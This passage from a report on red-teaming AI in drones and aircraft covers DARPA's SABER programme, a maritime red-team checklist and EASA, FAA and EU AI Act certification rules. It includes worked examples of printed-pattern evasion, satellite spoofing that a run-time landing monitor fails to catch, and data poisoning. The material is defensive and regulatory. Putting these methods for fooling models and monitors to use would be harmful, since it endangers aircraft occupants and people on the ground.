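SABER does not develop defences. Its red team will give the blue team feedback, but DARPA told bidders that making the systems more robust is out of scope. The title of *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) is a little misleading, because the article describes a contract for tools to find vulnerabilities.

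This keeps a small programme focused, but it means nobody in SABER is responsible for checking that a repair works. Repairs would also complicate the score, because if the blue team fixed a weakness between two experiments, *P* would rise and ARTE could fall even if the red team had improved.

DARPA must approve any publication, and participants in the exercises need a security clearance at SECRET level or higher. These restrictions make sense because a list of working attacks on vehicles about to enter service would help an enemy, and the United States may want to use the same attacks itself. DARPA confirmed to one bidder that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones are within scope, and it names US Cyber Command among the intended users of SABER's work.

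But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the results, and makers of civil drones may never learn that their aircraft have similar weaknesses. DARPA could publish success rates and general lessons without the attack designs. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which tested backdoor detectors, published its scores and many of its models.

### Contracts and results to December 2026

DARPA had planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the earliest contracts on public record date from 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3,888,370, according to SAM Daily's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4,699,075, according to the contract-tracking site BidPulsar. HigherGov (2026), a similar site, lists 51 bids and gives 31 January 2028 as the end of BAE's contract.

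In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, since Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that more awards were possible.

If February 2026 was the programme's first month, the original timetable puts the ground exercise between June 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. The red team could therefore have completed three of the four ground experiments by December 2026. No results from either exercise appear to be public. The ground results will be of limited use for judging drones, because drones operate from above, move freely in three dimensions and have fewer sensors.

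### What the National Academies advised the US Air Force

Two years before SABER, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion about laboratory research in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). According to the report, most published attacks need unimpeded access to the model, and the normal protections on Air Force systems would probably make them impractical.

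The committee considers ordinary hacking the most likely way to reach a model. It recommends that the Air Force extend "zero trust" to all its AI-enabled systems. Under zero trust, every user, device and program must prove its identity and its right to each piece of data, even inside the network. At the time, the Defense Department applied it only to its enterprise systems, broadly its office and business networks.

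Access controls cannot stop every attack. The committee points out that an attacker can design a pattern on an accessible model and use it on a protected one, or use camouflage and decoys that require no access. FlyTrap partly supports the first point, because one of its patterns also worked on commercial drones.

The committee therefore proposes red-team research on two scenarios. In one, the enemy cannot break into any computer but can use camouflage and concealment to influence training or deceive the model. In the other, the enemy first tries to break in and then attacks the AI. Running both would help an air force decide how much to spend on securing its networks and how much on securing the model.

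The committee's approach differs from SABER mainly in linking red-teaming to defence. When the red team finds an attack, developers train the model to resist it or build a detector for it, and testers check the result. The committee warns that such defences often fail against new attacks and that making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance. It asks the Air Force to fund research on this trade-off, including the option of having a person take over during an attack.

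Backdoors need a different kind of test, because testers can't try every possible trigger. The committee suggests installing a monitor for abnormal performance, making the model fail as if a trigger had appeared, and checking whether the monitor detects the failure. For a landing system, testers could replace the network's outputs with dangerous ones at random moments in simulated flights, then measure the monitor's detection rate, delay and false-alarm rate.

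Simulating failures tests the monitor without anyone having to find a backdoor's trigger, but the monitor can only detect behaviour that breaks its limits. A monitor that checks speed and descent rate would not react if a backdoor made the drone land smoothly on the wrong pad. The simulated failures should therefore include some that look like normal flying.

The committee also warns that an attacker who alters the test data could hide a weakness from testers. Even an attacker who can only read the data learns what the testers consider normal. The test data therefore need the same protection as the training data.

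### A red team on an autonomous vessel

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) present a checklist called RED-AI and try it on Bauza, an uncrewed experimental vessel that the University of Plymouth operates with the Royal Navy. Bauza deploys sensors to help search for submarines. An operator usually controls it from a remote centre over a satellite link. If the link fails, the vessel must either drift or continue without an operator. Errors by its AI matter most then, because nobody can correct them. A drone that loses its radio link has much the same problem.

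The checklist resembles a penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to break into its computers. The red team first agrees on the scope, risks and rules with the owner. It then gathers information and decides which attacks are plausible, so that it doesn't spend money on the others. The attacks cover the system's whole life, from development to decommissioning, and assume the attacker has either full access to the model's internals or none. The team then ranks the threats by how easy they are to carry out, what the attacker gains and how much harm they do. Finally, it reports to the owner, suggests repairs and retests the system after the repairs and periodically as new attacks appear.

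To avoid damaging the uncrewed vessel Bauza, the researchers put a mock-up of its AI software on a second one, Yellow Tin, and tested attacks on the collision model there. The test still included waves, reflections and other boats, and took less time to set up. Testers could similarly install an expensive drone's software on a cheap airframe, but the results would apply to the original only if the two aircraft had similar enough cameras, camera mountings and movement.

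Walter and colleagues report finding many vulnerabilities, from poisoning to printed patches. They withhold the full report to protect confidential information, and their published account leaves out the reporting and retesting stages. The trial is therefore good evidence that a red team can apply the checklist to a real system, but it does not show whether the repairs would have worked.

### Carrying out an assessment

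SABER's design, the National Academies' advice and RED-AI suggest seven steps for red-teaming: defining a threat model, establishing access, measuring a baseline, carrying out the attack, assessing its effect on the mission, reporting the results and retesting. These steps could be applied to a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that uses a camera and a neural network to look for trucks, and whose owner retrains the network every month on mission footage.

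The threat model describes who might attack the drone, what they want and what they can reach. An enemy on the ground could put decoys in front of the camera and might influence next month's training data, but would need to break into a computer to change the labels. MITRE ATLAS, a free public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, can help the red team avoid overlooking a technique. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. ATLAS covers all kinds of AI system, so the team still has to judge which techniques would work against a drone in flight.

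The team and the owner then agree on what the team may know, which computers and aircraft it may touch, and when it must stop. It is best to begin with the least access and add more later, because a team that has already seen the model's weights cannot run a true black-box test. A separate team could run that test instead.

Testers need enough flights without an attack to measure the drone's baseline performance. Suppose the drone completes 18 of 20 normal missions and 14 of 20 under attack. Even if the attack did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The testers would need about 60 flights of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming a real drop from 90% to 70%. They should also use the normal flights to measure the false-alarm rate of any detector on board.

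During the attack, the team should change one thing at a time and keep the route, weather and light as similar as possible. A harmless control, such as a plain sheet in place of a printed one, helps identify the cause. The team also records the time, money and access each attempt required, including failed ones.

An attack can badly disrupt the network but hardly affect the mission. Suppose a pattern reduces the network's chance of recognising a truck from 95% to 50% in each frame. If the drone sees the truck in ten frames and the errors are independent, it will miss the truck in all ten only about 0.1% of the time. In practice, the same pattern tends to cause the same error in successive frames, so the figure could be much higher. Testers need to fly whole missions, with the usual operator watching the screen, to measure an attack's effect on the mission. The National Academies note that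 the effect of attacks on people working with AI is poorly understood.

The report should give each attack's success rate, number of attempts, cost and level of access, along with the drone's false-alarm rate and any delay in detecting the attack. It should also list what the team did not test, so that the owner does not assume those parts are safe. Ranking the attacks as RED-AI does helps the owner decide what to fix first. For example, a cheap decoy that defeats one mission in five may deserve attention before a white-box attack that defeats every mission but requires stolen weights.

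After the repair, the red team repeats the original attack and then tries to adapt it to the new defence. The testers also repeat the normal missions, because the repair may have made the system perform worse on them. Suppose the repair reduces failures under attack from 30% to 15% but raises failures on normal flights from 10% to 14%. If the enemy attacks 5% of flights, the overall failure rate rises from 11% to about 14%. In this example, the repair lowers the overall rate only if the enemy attacks more than about 21% of flights, so the owner might switch it on only in areas where attacks are common.

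## What civil certification asks of a learned system under attack

DARPA decides how hard to test a military drone, but a civil manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before its aircraft can carry passengers, so the regulator's rules largely determine how much work it does on attacks. One system that would need approval is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and guides an airliner down to it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing system from the company Daedalean among the examples in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists software that looks for obstacles on drone delivery pads.

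In December 2026, an applicant in Europe or the United States would face general security rules not written with learned systems in mind, and machine-learning documents that are mostly drafts or guidance. The table gives the latest known status of each. The dates of EASA's AI documents come mainly from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September. The schedule for the joint industry standard comes from *WG-114*, the web page of the AI working group at EUROCAE, the European standards body.

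| Document | What it is | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ED-202A/DO-326A and companions | Aircraft security standards | In use |
| Part-IS | EU law on information security in aviation organisations | Applies to design and production companies since October 2025, and to airlines and most others since February 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance on machine learning | Published March 2024 |
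| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Extension to more autonomous systems | Draft of 3 June 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's proposed rules on AI | Published 10 November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint industry standard for machine learning | Draft in late October 2026, due 31 December |
| FAA AI safety roadmap | Strategy | First version, 2024 |
| EU AI Act | General EU law on AI | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |

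### Why safety and security get separate assessments

Safety engineers assign rates to random failures. On a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose each of two satellite receivers gives a wrong position once in 100,000 hours. If their faults are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which easily meets the target.

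A spoofer's signal reaches both of an aircraft's antennas at once. If one flight in 1,000 passes through a spoofed area, both receivers can be wrong that often, however well the manufacturer built them. An attacker can also choose when to act. A fault that occurs at random during a two-hour flight has a 1 in 60 chance of starting in the last two minutes, but someone who wants to cause a crash can time the attack for then.

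Security assessors can't measure the likelihood of an attack as they would a component's failure rate, so they assess how severe the result would be and how hard the attack is to carry out. This depends on judgement much more than a failure rate does, and the assessment can change as soon as somebody publishes an easier method. It is reasonable to keep the safety and security assessments separate, provided that the safety engineers find out which of the failures they treat as independent could be caused together by an attacker.

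### The airworthiness security process

The main standard for aircraft security is called ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States. The applicant identifies what it has to protect and where an outsider could reach it. It then lists possible attacks, judges their severity and difficulty, adds protections, and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. A companion standard, ED-203A/DO-356A, supplies the methods. Another, ED-204A/DO-355A, covers aircraft in service, including how airlines load software and look after cryptographic keys.

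In 2020 EASA wrote security requirements into its certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft. Its guidance on meeting them, AMC 20-42, also applies to airborne systems that contain machine learning. Applicants have to use a mix of analysis, reviews and "security-oriented robustness testing" to check that their protections work. The FAA has long set similar requirements through special conditions for individual designs, and in August 2024 it proposed to make them general rules.

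These requirements cover what the standards call intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, which is usually defined to include malware but exclude physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. For the landing system, an altered weights file clearly counts. A pattern painted beside the runway probably doesn't, because the attacker never touches the aircraft's electronics. False satellite signals are harder to classify, because they are forged data but arrive by radio through an antenna meant to accept outside signals. An applicant could therefore follow the process carefully and still give little thought to evasion attacks.

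### Part-IS and the company that trains the model

Part-IS covers the organisation, not the aircraft. It consists of two EU regulations, 2022/1645 and 2023/203, which are meant to protect aviation from information security risks, according to EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material*. The organisation must run an information security management system, a standing process for finding risks, treating them and checking the results. According to EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR* (2025), this system is meant to protect information so that the organisation can meet its operational and safety objectives. The organisation must also manage risks from its contractors and report serious incidents to its regulator.

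Of the binding rules applicants face today, Part-IS probably gives the strongest protection against data poisoning. The maker of the landing system would have to protect its runway photographs, labels and training computers, and control who can change them. But Part-IS has no technical test for poisoned data, so a company with excellent access control could still train on a genuine photograph of a scene that an attacker had staged.

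The rules protect the model's confidentiality less directly because they are meant to ensure safety. Under them, a stolen weights file matters mainly if it helps somebody attack an aircraft later, which the previous sections showed it often would.

### EASA's guidance names the attacks

EASA's Concept Paper goes further. It has three objectives for attacks on learned systems. The applicant should identify the security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning, document how it will reduce them, and verify that its protections work. The suggested ways of doing this cover most of the attacks in the earlier sections:

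- For poisoning, EASA advises applicants to consider an attacker who alters data to change the model's behaviour. It suggests STRIP, the overlay test for triggers described earlier, as one possible check before the model enters service.
- For evasion, it asks about small input changes that cause large changes in output, and points to its separate guidance on testing the model with adversarial cases.
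- For model extraction, it describes "oracle" attacks, in which someone queries the model with carefully chosen inputs. It warns that the loss goes beyond intellectual property because the answers can help an attacker design something more harmful.

The guidance also calls for accurate, complete and correctly labelled training data, and for proper protection of the data that aircraft record in service. A labelling check would catch crude poisoning, but not the painted symbol from the landing-pad example.

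EASA says that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the security of a learned system may decline faster than that of ordinary avionics. It therefore advises designers to make the system fail safely under unforeseen attacks. This is good advice, but the objectives set no minimum detection rate, no maximum false-alarm rate and no level of access that a tester should assume. They also do not explicitly require tests against an adaptive attacker, so two applicants could meet them with tests of very different strength. The examples of model extraction cover only attacks that use queries, not those that measure a processor's emissions.

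The Concept Paper isn't law, but its objectives can still affect whether an applicant gets approval. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that EASA can apply them to a particular project through special conditions. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. The draft of Issue 03 adds advanced automation (which may involve no person at all) and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August.

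### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, as described by the standards distributor iTeh, uses nearly the same list and gives criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. Sensor spoofing isn't on the Act's list, although an attacker who forges a satellite signal also gives the model a false input.

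The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law, so the maker of a landing system can't simply follow Article 15. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and the maker's practical duties will come from those rules. This avoids two separate approvals for the same aircraft, but "take into account" also lets rule-makers write requirements that are weaker or different.

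NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt. Its page describes it as detailed specifications written in response to the relevant part of the Act. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or team with them, and that it addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics. That summary does not list information security separately. EASA may be relying on its existing rules, since its terms of reference include Part-IS among the related regulations. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September paper does not mention publication of this second proposal.

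### A joint standard that sets security aside

ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary avionics software. Under DO-178C, engineers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it. This fails for a neural network because the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", according to an EASA research report quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, contrary to what the paper adds, but nobody can point to the weights that fulfil a particular requirement.

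A reviewer can question any line of ordinary code that matches no requirement, but a backdoor in a neural network has no such line. Coverage tests, which check that testing has exercised all the code, don't help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can give 100% coverage.

The joint standard addresses this gap with requirements for the data, the training and the finished model. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The draft also allows nothing above design assurance level C, on the scale avionics engineers use to rate each item from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

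Information security is outside the draft's scope. The draft has data quality requirements, but an applicant would have to look elsewhere for requirements on poisoning, extraction and spoofing. According to the presentation, the process also treats the supporting hardware, including sensors, as "random hardware". That works for a camera that breaks down, but a spoofed sensor is working properly and its error isn't random.

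The committee set up a security subgroup in July 2025, and EUROCAE lists a separate security report, also in draft and due on 31 December 2026. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and planned to publish the main standard in June 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, the method behind many AI pilots, is not due until June 2027.

### The FAA starts with individual projects

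The FAA's roadmap, as described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, sets out seven principles instead of detailed rules: work within the existing aviation system, put safety first, avoid treating AI as a person, separate "learned" from "learning" AI, proceed in steps, start where the risk is low, and use industry standards. None is specifically about attackers. The principle of not treating AI as a person is a useful reminder that the designer remains accountable. Separating "learned" from "learning" AI means that the FAA will begin with models that stay frozen after release, which removes the danger of poisoning in service.

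Applicants and the FAA agree case by case on what evidence is needed. Collins Aerospace went through this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D, since a bad recommendation would waste fuel before it endangered anyone. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted a way of showing compliance. This is a sensible first case, but it offers little guidance for a network that steers an aircraft during descent.

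In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed properties it wants applicants to measure in the finished model, including the model's expected error, how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, which is the property most closely related to evasion attacks. The accounts of the roadmap give no specific requirement on poisoned data, copied weights or false sensor signals, so an American applicant would have to address these through the general security process.

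### A monitor that stops a bad landing

Run-time assurance is meant to make a learned function safe without proving that the function is correct. A simple monitor, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, checks the aircraft against fixed limits. If the learned function takes the aircraft outside those limits, the monitor switches control to a conventional backup. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers such designs.

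In the landing example, the monitor takes the aircraft's height *h* from a radio altimeter. It calculates the distance *d* to the touchdown point from the satellite position and a stored map. The aircraft should descend at 3 degrees, so the height error is

*e* = *h* − *d* · tan 3°.

If *e* goes beyond 15 metres in either direction, the backup abandons the landing and climbs. In an example over flat ground, an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second is on the correct path two kilometres out, at a height of about 105 metres and descending at 3.7 metres a second.

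Now suppose an attacker has placed a pattern beside the runway that makes the network estimate that the aircraft is too high and command a descent of 8 metres a second. The aircraft drops another 4.3 metres below the correct path every second, so the monitor reacts after about 3.5 seconds, at a height of 77 metres, without having to recognise the pattern or detect an attack. If the backup needs two seconds to respond and then pulls up at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses another 8 × 2 + 8²/(2 × 2) = 32 metres. It levels off at about 45 metres and climbs away.

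The limit has to balance false alarms against late detection. If *e* normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a limit of 15 metres would give a false alarm in about 0.27% of independent checks. With ten such checks on each approach, about one landing in 37 would end in a needless climb, which no airline would accept. A limit of 25 metres would make false alarms extremely rare, but the aircraft in the example would level off at only 27 metres.

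### The same monitor with a spoofed position

On another approach, mist obscures the runway, so the network relies more on the satellite position. Over four minutes, a spoofer moves that position 600 metres closer to the runway, at 2.5 metres a second. When the aircraft is 2 kilometres from the touchdown point, both the network and the monitor receive a distance of 1.4 kilometres.

The network therefore brings the aircraft down to 73 metres, the correct height for 1.4 kilometres, when it should be at 105 metres. The radio altimeter correctly reads 73 metres and the monitor compares this with the false distance, so *e* is zero. The aircraft flies a smooth approach to a point 600 metres short of its intended touchdown point. If it was meant to touch down 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, it hits the ground 300 metres before the runway begins.

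Verifying the monitor's code more thoroughly would not help, because the code is correct. The designer has to give the monitor a distance measurement that the spoofer can't change. At an airport with an instrument landing system, the monitor could use the radio beams that mark the correct path, and the attacker would have to forge those too. It could also compare the satellite and inertial positions. If the inertial position drifts by about 2 kilometres an hour, it will drift roughly 130 metres in four minutes, so a 600-metre disagreement over that time would stand out. But an attacker who introduced the same error gradually over an hour could hide it in the normal drift.

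The network and the monitor also share the navigation database, so if someone changes the runway's location there, both will use the wrong location. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend tracking where such data came from and checking its consistency on board.

EASA's guidance covers part of this problem. Under it, designers who duplicate a function should check that the items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. But records from normal flights could show no correlation between two systems that fail together when someone transmits a false signal, so the designer has to trace each input back to its physical source.

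This could also decide whether the landing system gets approval. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not initially accept learned parts at levels A or B, even when the network is a small part of a larger system. Automatic landing in fog normally requires level A. A designer would want to put the network at level C and rely on a conventional monitor at level A, but would presumably have to show that the monitor can prevent a crash on its own. That is harder to show if the monitor and the network share a satellite receiver.

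### A backup made from a lookup table

Another kind of run-time check stores corrections for the network's known mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this on simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. They ran the network on every point of a grid of possible encounters and stored the correct answer wherever its advice differed from the original table. In use, a check module searches this store for the situation first and runs the network only if it finds nothing.

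In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the data. The combined system gave the correct answer at every grid point. It was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. This is a strong guarantee against the network's own errors, but it does not automatically cover situations between grid points.

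It gives no protection against a phantom aircraft, because it reproduces the original table's reaction to one. It also would not work for the landing camera, because no table exists with the correct answer for every possible picture. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that found no single assurance method sufficient at all levels of criticality, and the landing example supports this.

### Are frozen models and backups enough?

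Regulators have good reasons to start with frozen models and conventional backups. A frozen network can't learn in service to accept an attack, the way the cooling-fan detector did. If the function only advises the crew, they can ignore it. For something like the Collins altitude tool, a long campaign of attacks would cost a lot and probably improve safety very little.

The results of mandatory adversarial tests would also be hard to judge. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below about 0.1%, which is still far above one in a billion. That limit applies only to the attack tested, and a real attacker would look for a different one. Applicants might also design their systems to pass a fixed list of tests.

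Freezing a model does not remove a backdoor already in it, and the manufacturer then installs the same backdoor in every aircraft. Freezing doesn't stop evasion either, since FlyTrap worked without the trackers learning anything new. Conventional backups have the weakness seen in the spoofed approach, and crews who have had many false terrain warnings may not take over in time.

Ordinary robustness tests are a poor substitute for testing against attacks. Suppose a simple model computes a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with every weight of size *w*, and each pixel can change by *ε*. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the total typically moves by about *ε·w·*√*n*. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move it by *ε·w·n*, which for 10,000 pixels is 100 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but a model can easily pass a test with random noise and fail against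 a designed pattern.

On balance, adversarial testing should be mandatory for learned functions that steer an aircraft near the ground or near other traffic, and optional for minor advisory tools. Testing the whole system could avoid the problem of setting a pass mark for the network. A red team would get an agreed level of access and amount of time, and the aircraft would have to stay within safe limits, or hand over safely, during the strongest attack the team found. Testers could do most of this in a simulator. A single approach with gradual spoofing would have exposed the weakness in the landing system's shared receiver, which a test of the network alone would have missed.
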